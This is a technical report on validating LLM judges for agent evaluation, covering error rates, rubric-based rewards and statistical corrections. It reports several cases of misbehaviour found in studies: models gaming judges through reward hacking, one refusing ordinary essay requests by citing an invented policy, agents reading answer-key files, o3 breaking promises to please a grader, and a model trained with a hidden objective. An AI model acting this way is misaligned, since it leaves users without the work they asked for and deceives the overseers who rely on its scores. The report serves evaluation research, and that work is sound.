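Severe overselling is rare enough that a judge with low error rates could still give a misleading count. For example, if 100 of 10,000 sessions contained it, a judge that detected 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would report 288 cases, 198 of them false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
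| Severe overselling | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No severe overselling | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags, or about 31%, are right. The judge would report a rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If 35% of sessions contained the behaviour, 96% of the same judge's flags would be right, so false flags are much less of a problem for overselling of any kind in SWE-chat.

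If both error rates are known, the earlier formula can correct the count: (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With the same 288 flags, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would give a prevalence of 1.6%, and a rate of 2.5% would give 0.4%. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a point takes about 3,000 hand-labelled sessions without the behaviour.

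Small validation sets can't provide that precision. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and 1% of runs were real cases, only about 22% of the judge's flags would be right, even if it caught every real case.

Having a second judge check every flag helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first judge raises about 90 correct flags and 200 wrong ones, and the second keeps 90% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. About 81 correct flags and 20 wrong ones would remain, so about 80% would be right. The improvement would be smaller if both judges misread the same sessions.

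Transluce's severe flags are probably more reliable than those in the example. Its judge flagged only 0.1% of the company's own sessions as severe, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been much higher than that. The rate could be higher on SWE-chat, where milder overselling was much more common, so the judge had more chances to mistake a mild case for a severe one. People could settle this by reviewing the 86 or so sessions it flagged there. Finding the cases it missed would take far more work. In the example, a reviewer would have to read about 970 unflagged sessions to find one missed case.

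## What happens when models are trained or selected against a judge

Nearly all the judges described so far scored work that nobody had optimised to get high scores from them. Their error rates therefore can't settle Karpathy's objection that training will find the outputs a judge wrongly rewards, even if those outputs are rare at first. In 2026 several research groups tested the objection by training models against judges and checking the results independently of the reward. Most of them trained models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to give single answers to medical, scientific or mathematical questions, and there is less evidence about agents.

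### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many questions have no answer key, so developers write a rubric for each one and give every criterion a weight. One step of training then works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer.
3. A program adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the total weight. The result is a reward between 0 and 1.
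4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose a rubric for scoring four answers has two desirable criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, and an undesirable one, worth 2 points if avoided. All four answers avoid it. Answer A meets both desirable criteria and earns 1.0. B meets only the first and earns 0.7, C meets only the second and earns 0.5, and D meets neither and earns 0.2. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces A and B, which score above it.

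If the judge wrongly credits D with both desirable criteria, D earns 1.0 and the average rises to 0.8. Training then reinforces D as strongly as A and discourages B, a decent answer.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way. They trained it separately on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers with the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training.

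Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
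| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The last column can reflect inconsistent judging as well as reward hacking. The judge can give a new credit for text similar to what it previously rejected, and such errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements run out. The reward curves are clearer evidence of reward hacking. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, but with GPT-OSS-120B the two scores stayed close together.

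Starting with a larger model didn't help. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The medical model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

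The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another third, the judge credited a point the answer implied but never stated. In most of the rest, it accepted a related point in place of the specific one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones might prevent many of the mistakes over partly met criteria with either judge.

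### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria about what an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to criteria about being correct or leaving things out. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers grew longer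 and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the link to the rubrics' balance is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model on rubrics with a different balance.

Quality still fell less with the stronger judge. In a separate comparison of all four runs, judges without the rubric scored overall quality. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

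The judges in all of these comparisons, including the reference panel, are language models. The panel's marks on individual criteria matched those of human experts about as well as experts match each other, but that doesn't validate its overall preferences. It may penalize long answers more than doctors or patients would. However, models from three companies agreed on the direction of every change, so the peculiarities of a single model are unlikely to explain the results.

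A rubric for an agent could easily have the same gap, because its author can list the changes a customer asked for but not every change the agent shouldn't make. Training on such a rubric might reward an agent for doing more than it was asked, which makes a state check for side effects more important.

### When training fools the reference judge too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct and called it the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained three models against each type of judge, and had the gold judge score those models' outputs.

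The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
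| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict how good the models trained against it would be. The judge with the highest agreement gave its models nearly perfect scores while the gold judge's scores for them collapsed, and the judge with the lowest agreement produced models that the gold judge rated highly. Using larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the collapse.

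The high scores in the last two rows went to poor answers. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, citing an invented usage policy that banned such essays. It then added a note saying that it had been right to refuse. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against them. This is an extreme case of a judge accepting a model's description of its own answer. The model learned the strategy through training alone.

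The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. GPT-4.1 picked the Llama model's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, enough to rank this small model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Models trained from Qwen did less well there.

Liu and colleagues found that models scored well with the gold judge only if their training judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning. The two judges then probably shared weaknesses, so the same outputs fooled both. A developer who uses a second judge to check a training run should therefore choose one unrelated to the first. Even this may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, although OpenAI made both it and GPT-OSS-120B.

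A reference judge is better at revealing reward hacking than at ruling it out. If its score falls while the training judge's score rises, something has probably gone wrong, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge. If both scores rise, the model may have improved or may have fooled both judges. Reading a few dozen answers would have shown which had happened here.

### Which flaw a model exploits first

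Every judge has flaws, but most never affect training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which ones will. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and the only reward came from a judge that compared the model's answer with the correct one. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted 14 known kinds of worthless answer and how often the model produced each kind.

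They call the product of these two rates a pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of samples in a training step, it gives the number of worthless answers that the judge will reward per step at the start:

rewarded samples per step = samples per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 samples per step, a pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 13% of the time earns about 1.3. The model should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though it produces the second twice as often. In the main experiment, the model did not come to exploit any pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step.

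That experiment had 36 runs and seven judges, and the model exploited a judge in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been correct in 6 of those runs, and predictions based only on the model's own rate in 2. Lyu and colleagues then did six more runs in which exposure and one of the two rates predicted different patterns, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

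They also tried blocking a pattern with a fixed rule. In the two runs that blocked the previously winning pattern, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. This supports Karpathy's expectation that a judge retrained to reject one worthless output will have other weaknesses.

Exposure also explains why the model exploited a more accurate judge more often. On hard problems, it exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Developers measure accuracy on ordinary answers, where worthless patterns almost never appear. The more accurate judge accepted two of those patterns 63% and 61% of the time, while the other accepted them 13% and 37% of the time. Training started from the same models with both judges, so the difference in exploitation came from these acceptance rates rather than from accuracy.

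Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the algorithm measured each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If a share q of the answers passes, each passing answer scores

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On hard problems, about a fifth of the answers passed, so each passing answer got a score of about 1.9. On easy problems, about two-thirds passed, and each got a score of about 0.7. A worthless answer that passes is therefore reinforced much more strongly when real successes are rare, as they are on difficult agent tasks.

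The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to train the patterns into the model first. The original model produced any of the 14 in only 19 of 174,760 samples. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded only about 0.03 samples per step. In the main runs, patterns that took hold had been rewarded at least 234 times beforehand. At that rate, this would take more than 8,000 steps, and the runs lasted 300. So the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included the patterns, which for the main runs made up about a quarter of the examples. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation. The study is good evidence about which flaw a model exploits once it produces several, but it doesn't show how often models start producing them unprompted.

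Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, added the bias themselves to study the timing. One judge scored the answers normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks with four biases each, and it exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases.

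Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The model was slowest to exploit self-praise, which early in training was more common in bad answers than in good ones, so learning to do the task would at first have made it rarer. In the two cases without exploitation, the researchers think the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to find in time. Both explanations fit the idea that exploitation depends on exposure to the feature, but six cases can't establish a general rule.

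The damage depended on the bias. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and ordinary training raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, while bonuses for certain words and for a warm tone still left it slightly above the original.

### Slowing exploitation down

If a model learns a trick that scores well on a fixed rubric, the rubric rewards that trick at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time. They scored all answers to the same question on the same criteria so that the comparison between them stayed fair. They trained models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge.

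These are the reference judge's scores for the largest model:

| Subject | Criteria left out | Peak score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Dropout preserved 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, but the scores still fell after their peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5%, about 10 points more than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is therefore a useful precaution when the best stopping point is unknown, but it is a poor substitute for stopping in time.

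The training judge's score does not show when the peak occurs. Yang and colleagues ran their reference judge only every 20 steps, because it costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

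Random dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the model can still earn a reward for it 75% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the reference judge's scores further in both subjects. The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, did slightly worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

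Dropout can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such faults before training. One model writes a poor answer that still meets every criterion, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. FrontierCode uses a similar manual check, in which the people who wrote a task try to pass it with a bad solution.

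When the better of two answers was already known, the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Small models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4.1 did the scoring and one of the three benchmarks was Arena-Hard, where Liu and colleagues' model had fooled the same judge with refusals.

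### Selecting prompts for agents

None of these experiments trained an agent. The nearest practical evidence is in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), which describes months of automatic prompt improvement for agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. One model rewrites the agent's prompt, the agent runs again, and the system keeps the version that scores best. This is selection rather than training because the agent's underlying model never changes, although the repeated rewriting brings it closer to training.

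In one case, a new prompt told the agent to use the judge's favoured vocabulary in every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. A final test on held-out cases wouldn't have exposed this, because the judge would have favoured the same vocabulary there.

Developers can also tune a judge too closely to the cases they use to check it. Wahi adjusted the prompt of a code-quality judge until its scores matched the reference exactly on 80% of a 15-project subset. On the full set of 54 projects, the same prompt matched on 51.9%. The obvious explanation is overfitting, but there are two others:

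- Eighty percent of 15 is 12 projects, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Some of the fall could be chance.
- Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 projects, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. If the tuning subset was the 15 that people scored, as it seems to have been, the judge matched on about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of that gap could come from the change of labeller.

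Either way, the 80% was a poor guide to how the judge would perform on new projects.

Some of the worst failures had little to do with the judge's assessments. In one case, the rewriting model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the resulting output, so it gave everything a 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because most human scores were near the middle, and the system then chose the broken prompt as the best. In another case, agents found files containing the expected answers and passed all 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to files. The perfect score exposed the cheating because a mistake in one case's answer key made that case impossible to pass honestly.

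Wahi now plants impossible cases and lets fixed checks overrule the judge. The checks limit how much a prompt can change, look for instructions to read files, and reject any prompt that changes the required output format. In about 50 rounds, these and other safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. They offer less protection against a prompt that merely appeals to the judge's preferences, since it can satisfy every fixed rule.

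### Agents that act on what the grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 depended on what it believed a grader would reward. They used versions of the model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader could be a set of software tests, so the results aren't specific to language model judges.

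The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
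|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so the large effect came from the documents that said the grader wanted honesty. That is only partly reassuring, because the model became honest when it believed honesty would score well, while the same documents said its developers wanted something else. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided with the grader more often, even on matters as trivial as code style, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations.

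These results affect how far we can trust exposure as a warning. Lyu and colleagues' small model had to produce a worthless pattern by chance before training could reinforce it, but a model that reasons about its grader might try to exploit a flaw without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues showed that this is possible in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model they had deliberately trained to please its graders. They first used invented documents to teach it that the reward models in its training make 52 mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones described in a news article in its prompt. If capable agents come to behave this way through ordinary training, sampling the starting model will miss some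 of the flaws they later exploit.

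## How to design a validation study that answers the objections

The error rates a team measures before training may not hold afterwards and may differ between agents. The table pairs each objection with evidence that would answer it.

| Objection | Evidence that would answer it | Result that would count against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't resolve close comparisons | False-pass and false-fail rates for each agent separately | Rates that differ enough to explain the measured gap |
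| The judge and the agent learned the same errors | Judges from two model families, each scoring confirmed failures by agents from both | More false passes for agents from the judge's own family |
| The judge believes the agent's account | Recorded runs with only the agent's account rewritten | Failed runs that pass after the rewrite |
| Training will find the judge's flaws | An audit before training and human checks during it | The judge's scores keep rising after people's scores stop |
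| Scores stop being comparable when the judge changes | A frozen judge version and stored trajectories | Different verdicts on the same stored runs |

An overall agreement figure can't replace the separate error rates in the first row. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that 97% agreement guarantees the right order only for agents whose true success rates differ by more than 6 points. In the worst case, the 3% of errors all raise one agent's score and lower the other's. Dorner and colleagues also describe how a judge could rank agents backwards. If the judge marks yes-or-no answers against its own, and every agent is right whenever the judge is, a better agent can gain right answers only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those answers wrong, so the better agent scores lower.

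The shared-training test needs agents and judges from two model families. Suppose a Claude judge passes 20% of the failed runs by Claude agents and 12% of those by GPT agents. The judge may favour its own family, or the Claude agents' failures may be harder to spot. If a GPT judge passes about the same percentages of the same runs, the difference probably lies in the failures. If it instead passes 12% of the Claude agents' failed runs and 20% of the GPT agents', each judge is missing more of its own family's mistakes. Wahi used one model family throughout, so could not distinguish flaws common to all judges from flaws specific to that family.

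The sycophancy test should also include edits that change whether the run succeeded, so that it measures sensitivity as well as invariance. For reward hacking, the team can measure exposure before training, then have people read some of the highest-scoring outputs at regular intervals.

Freezing the judge keeps its standard fixed, but the agents still change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* whether a fine-tuned judge stays useful as newer models appear. A team that keeps an old judge should therefore label some runs from each new agent.

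### Define success before reading any verdict

People labelling the airline run need to know whether "success" means following the policy, completing the request or satisfying the customer. If they decide after seeing the verdicts, they may adopt the judge's standard without noticing. Im avoided this by defining three separate questions that didn't refer to any scorer.

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) followed a sensible order of work for a judge of agent trajectories. Their agents used "skills", reusable documents of instructions. The judge decided whether a run had tested each instruction and, if so, whether the agent had followed it.

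1. The researchers fixed a plan for the sample size, then drew pairs of an instruction and a trajectory from a range of skills and tasks.
2. Two people labelled the pairs independently, to check that people could apply the rubric consistently.
3. The judge labelled the same pairs with the same rubric.
4. The researchers froze the prompt and the format of the evidence, then used the judge on the full set.

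The judge agreed with people 88.6% of the time on whether a run had tested an instruction, and 81.9% of the time when the label also covered whether the agent had followed it. Under the rubric, an agent's claim that it had complied didn't count as evidence, which removes one way for sycophancy to affect the judge's scores.

Tan and colleagues froze the prompt only after comparing the judge's decisions with people's. A team that adjusts its prompt during such a comparison needs a second set of labelled runs to measure agreement. Wahi's results suggest this, since agreement fell from 80% on the tuning subset to 51.9% outside it.

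Reviewers should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, the agents' names or each other's labels. They should have at least as much evidence as the judge, including the final database where there is one. The team should report how often the reviewers agreed before discussing their differences, because discussion removes the disagreement that readers need to know about. It should also repeat the main analysis on the labels the reviewers agreed on independently, as Im did.

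### Why failed runs set the sample size

Only failed runs can reveal a false-pass rate. For an estimated rate b from n failed runs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(b(1 − b) / n)

If the scorer wrongly passes an estimated 10% of failed runs, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 8 percentage points with 50 failed runs and 2.6 points with 500. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, finding 500 failures means labelling about 2,500 runs. That would take about 1,250 hours at half an hour per run, the time Zhuge and colleagues' experts needed.

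Comparing two agents takes even more labels. If both false-pass rates are near 10%, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 50 failed runs per agent and 3.7 with 500. Most of the validation studies described earlier labelled about 100 runs in total, so they couldn't have detected the differences in error rates that reverse close comparisons.

Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than attempts at different tasks. Suppose the 500 failures are ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the judge's errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The 500 failures then give only about as much information as 135 independent runs, and the margin of error is 5 points instead of 2.6.

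A team can save effort by choosing runs according to the judge's verdict, but it then has to weight the results. The judge from the start of the report passed 90% of runs and had a false-pass rate of 70%. If a team labels 100 of the runs it passed and 100 of those it failed, it should find on average 15.6 bad runs in the first group and 60 in the second. Dividing 15.6 by 75.6 gives a false-pass rate of 21%, far below the true 70%. The judge passed nine times as many runs as it failed, so each passed run in the sample should count nine times. The 15.6 bad runs then count as about 140, and the weighted rate is 140 / (140 + 60), or 70%.

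### Correcting the judge's score

Once a team knows the two error rates, it can estimate the true success rate p from the judge's score q:

p = (q − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

For agent A in the earlier comparison, the judge's false-positive rate was 30%, its false-negative rate was 5%, and it gave the agent a score of 62.5%. The corrected score is (0.625 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 50%, which is the agent's true score. Dividing by 0.65 also increases the sampling error by about half. With Im's default judge, the correction would increase the sampling error about 22-fold.

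The error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes both sources of error. Suppose people label 200 of agent A's runs, half of which failed. By their variance formula, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 7.7 points even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other runs. Without the judge, the share of the 200 runs that people passed would be a more precise estimate, with a margin of 6.9 points.

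Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worthwhile. In the most favourable case, where the agent succeeds half the time, a judge with two equal error rates needs both to be below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tested against Chatbot Arena's human votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

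They also suggest using labels more efficiently by labelling about ten successes and ten failures as a pilot, then dividing the remaining labels between successes and failures according to which error rate adds more uncertainty. For the judge of agent A, their approximate rule assigns about 60% of the labels to failed runs. Nobody knows which runs failed before labelling them, so this works best when a state check or an older set of labels can suggest which ones probably did.

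### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels in a different way. The judge scores a large number of runs, people label a small random sample of them, and the difference between the two on that sample serves as the correction:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the labelled sample)

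For example, the judge passes 62.5% of 2,000 runs. On another 200 runs, people pass 49% and the judge passes 61%. The judge's pass rate is about 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 runs is 50.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they track human labels poorly, so with enough labels a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

The table compares three ways to use 200 random labels for agent A, again with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

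| Method | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 6.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 7.7 |
| PPI++ | 5.1 |

PPI++ does better because it also uses the success rate among the labelled runs, whereas the error-rate correction uses those runs only to estimate the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient for pass-or-fail verdicts.

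The gain is still modest. Without a judge, a margin of 5.1 points would take about 360 human labels, so the judge has saved about 160. Dorner and colleagues prove that adding a judge to a set of human labels gives at most the precision of 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the agent succeeds, that factor can't exceed two, however many runs the judge scores.

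This limit matters most for strong agents. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the judge is right 85% of the time, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, it can at best cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. Checking a task is sometimes much easier than doing it, especially for a judge that can query the database, and the saving could then be larger. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments with a knowledge test and chat answers, pass-or-fail verdicts saved more than half the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

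Prediction-powered inference works on agent runs as well as chat answers, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a case study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels agent runs. Reviewers have to pick runs at random, or at least with known probabilities. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the choice doesn't depend on earlier results. A reviewer who keeps picking runs like the last bad one would violate that assumption.

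### When a correction makes the comparison worse

A team can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them to correct every new agent's score only if the rates are the same for all agents. Agent C succeeded as often as A, but the judge passed half of C's failures and gave it 72.5%. Correcting that score with A's error rates gives (0.725 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 65%, which increases C's false lead over A from 10 points to 15.

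*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case in which Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
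| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction divided by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using the same rates for both models made a wrong result much worse and gave it a narrow interval, while using separate rates made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at three times the true value, which fell outside the interval.

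The paper proposes comparing the two models' factors and distrusting shared rates if they differ. This check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference between the factors included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model when the two were almost equally accurate.

The check is unreliable partly because two agents can have the same factor but different error rates. Suppose agent D also succeeds half the time, but the judge's false-pass rate for it is 20% and its false-fail rate is 15%. The factor is 0.65, the same as for A. The judge passes D 52.5% of the time, and correcting that with A's rates gives 35%, 15 points too low. A team should therefore compare false-pass and false-fail rates separately across agents.

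Error rates can also change over time, for example when a provider updates a hosted judge, when agents learn to write more persuasive reports, or when the tasks get harder. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction remains valid when agents' success rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Basic prediction-powered inference doesn't, because it requires the labelled runs to come from the same population as the rest. A change in task difficulty may well alter the error rates too, so with either method it is safest to label a fresh random sample.

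*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. That could help if a judge is accurate on refunds but not on cancellations, provided each group has enough labels.

Correcting for a known bias without checking the correction against human labels is also risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing a judge's preference for longer answers helped when length was unrelated to quality. On Nectar, where the reference rankings favoured detail, the method recovered a smaller share of the top two answers with the adjustment (0.52) than without it (0.58).

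### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

Some teams only want to know whether a judge could take one reviewer's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 labelled items:

1. Leave out one person, and measure how well that person's labels match the others'.
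2. Measure how well the judge's labels match the same group.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the person who was left out, after an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical for long agent runs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how agreement within the group changes. The judge passes if the results show with confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For instance, if the human labels have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60, the mixed group's agreement has to stay above 0.56.

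Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 sets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others. One set of photographs had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that set, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

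About 100 items were often enough, far fewer than the 500 failures above, because the test checks only whether a judge is roughly as good as another person. A judge can pass and still have an unknown false-pass rate, or different rates for different agents. The test also can't reveal a mistake that the judge and the reviewers share. If all three reviewers miss the booking date in the airline run, a judge that also misses it will score well for agreeing with them.

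None of the 20 datasets consists of agent runs, and few existing agent studies could use either test. Both tests need at least three annotators, and Im had only two. Ma and colleagues had three experts label the same 100 runs, so their data would qualify.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A judge can easily match reviewers who hardly agree with one another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, randomly chosen labels began to pass their test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among Im's annotators on policy compliance was not far above 0.2.

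Low agreement between reviewers can mean that they were careless or that the question has no single right answer. For example, an airline's policy might cover cancellations for "illness" without saying whether a sick child counts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that such questions affect which judge a team selects and what it concludes about the system being judged.

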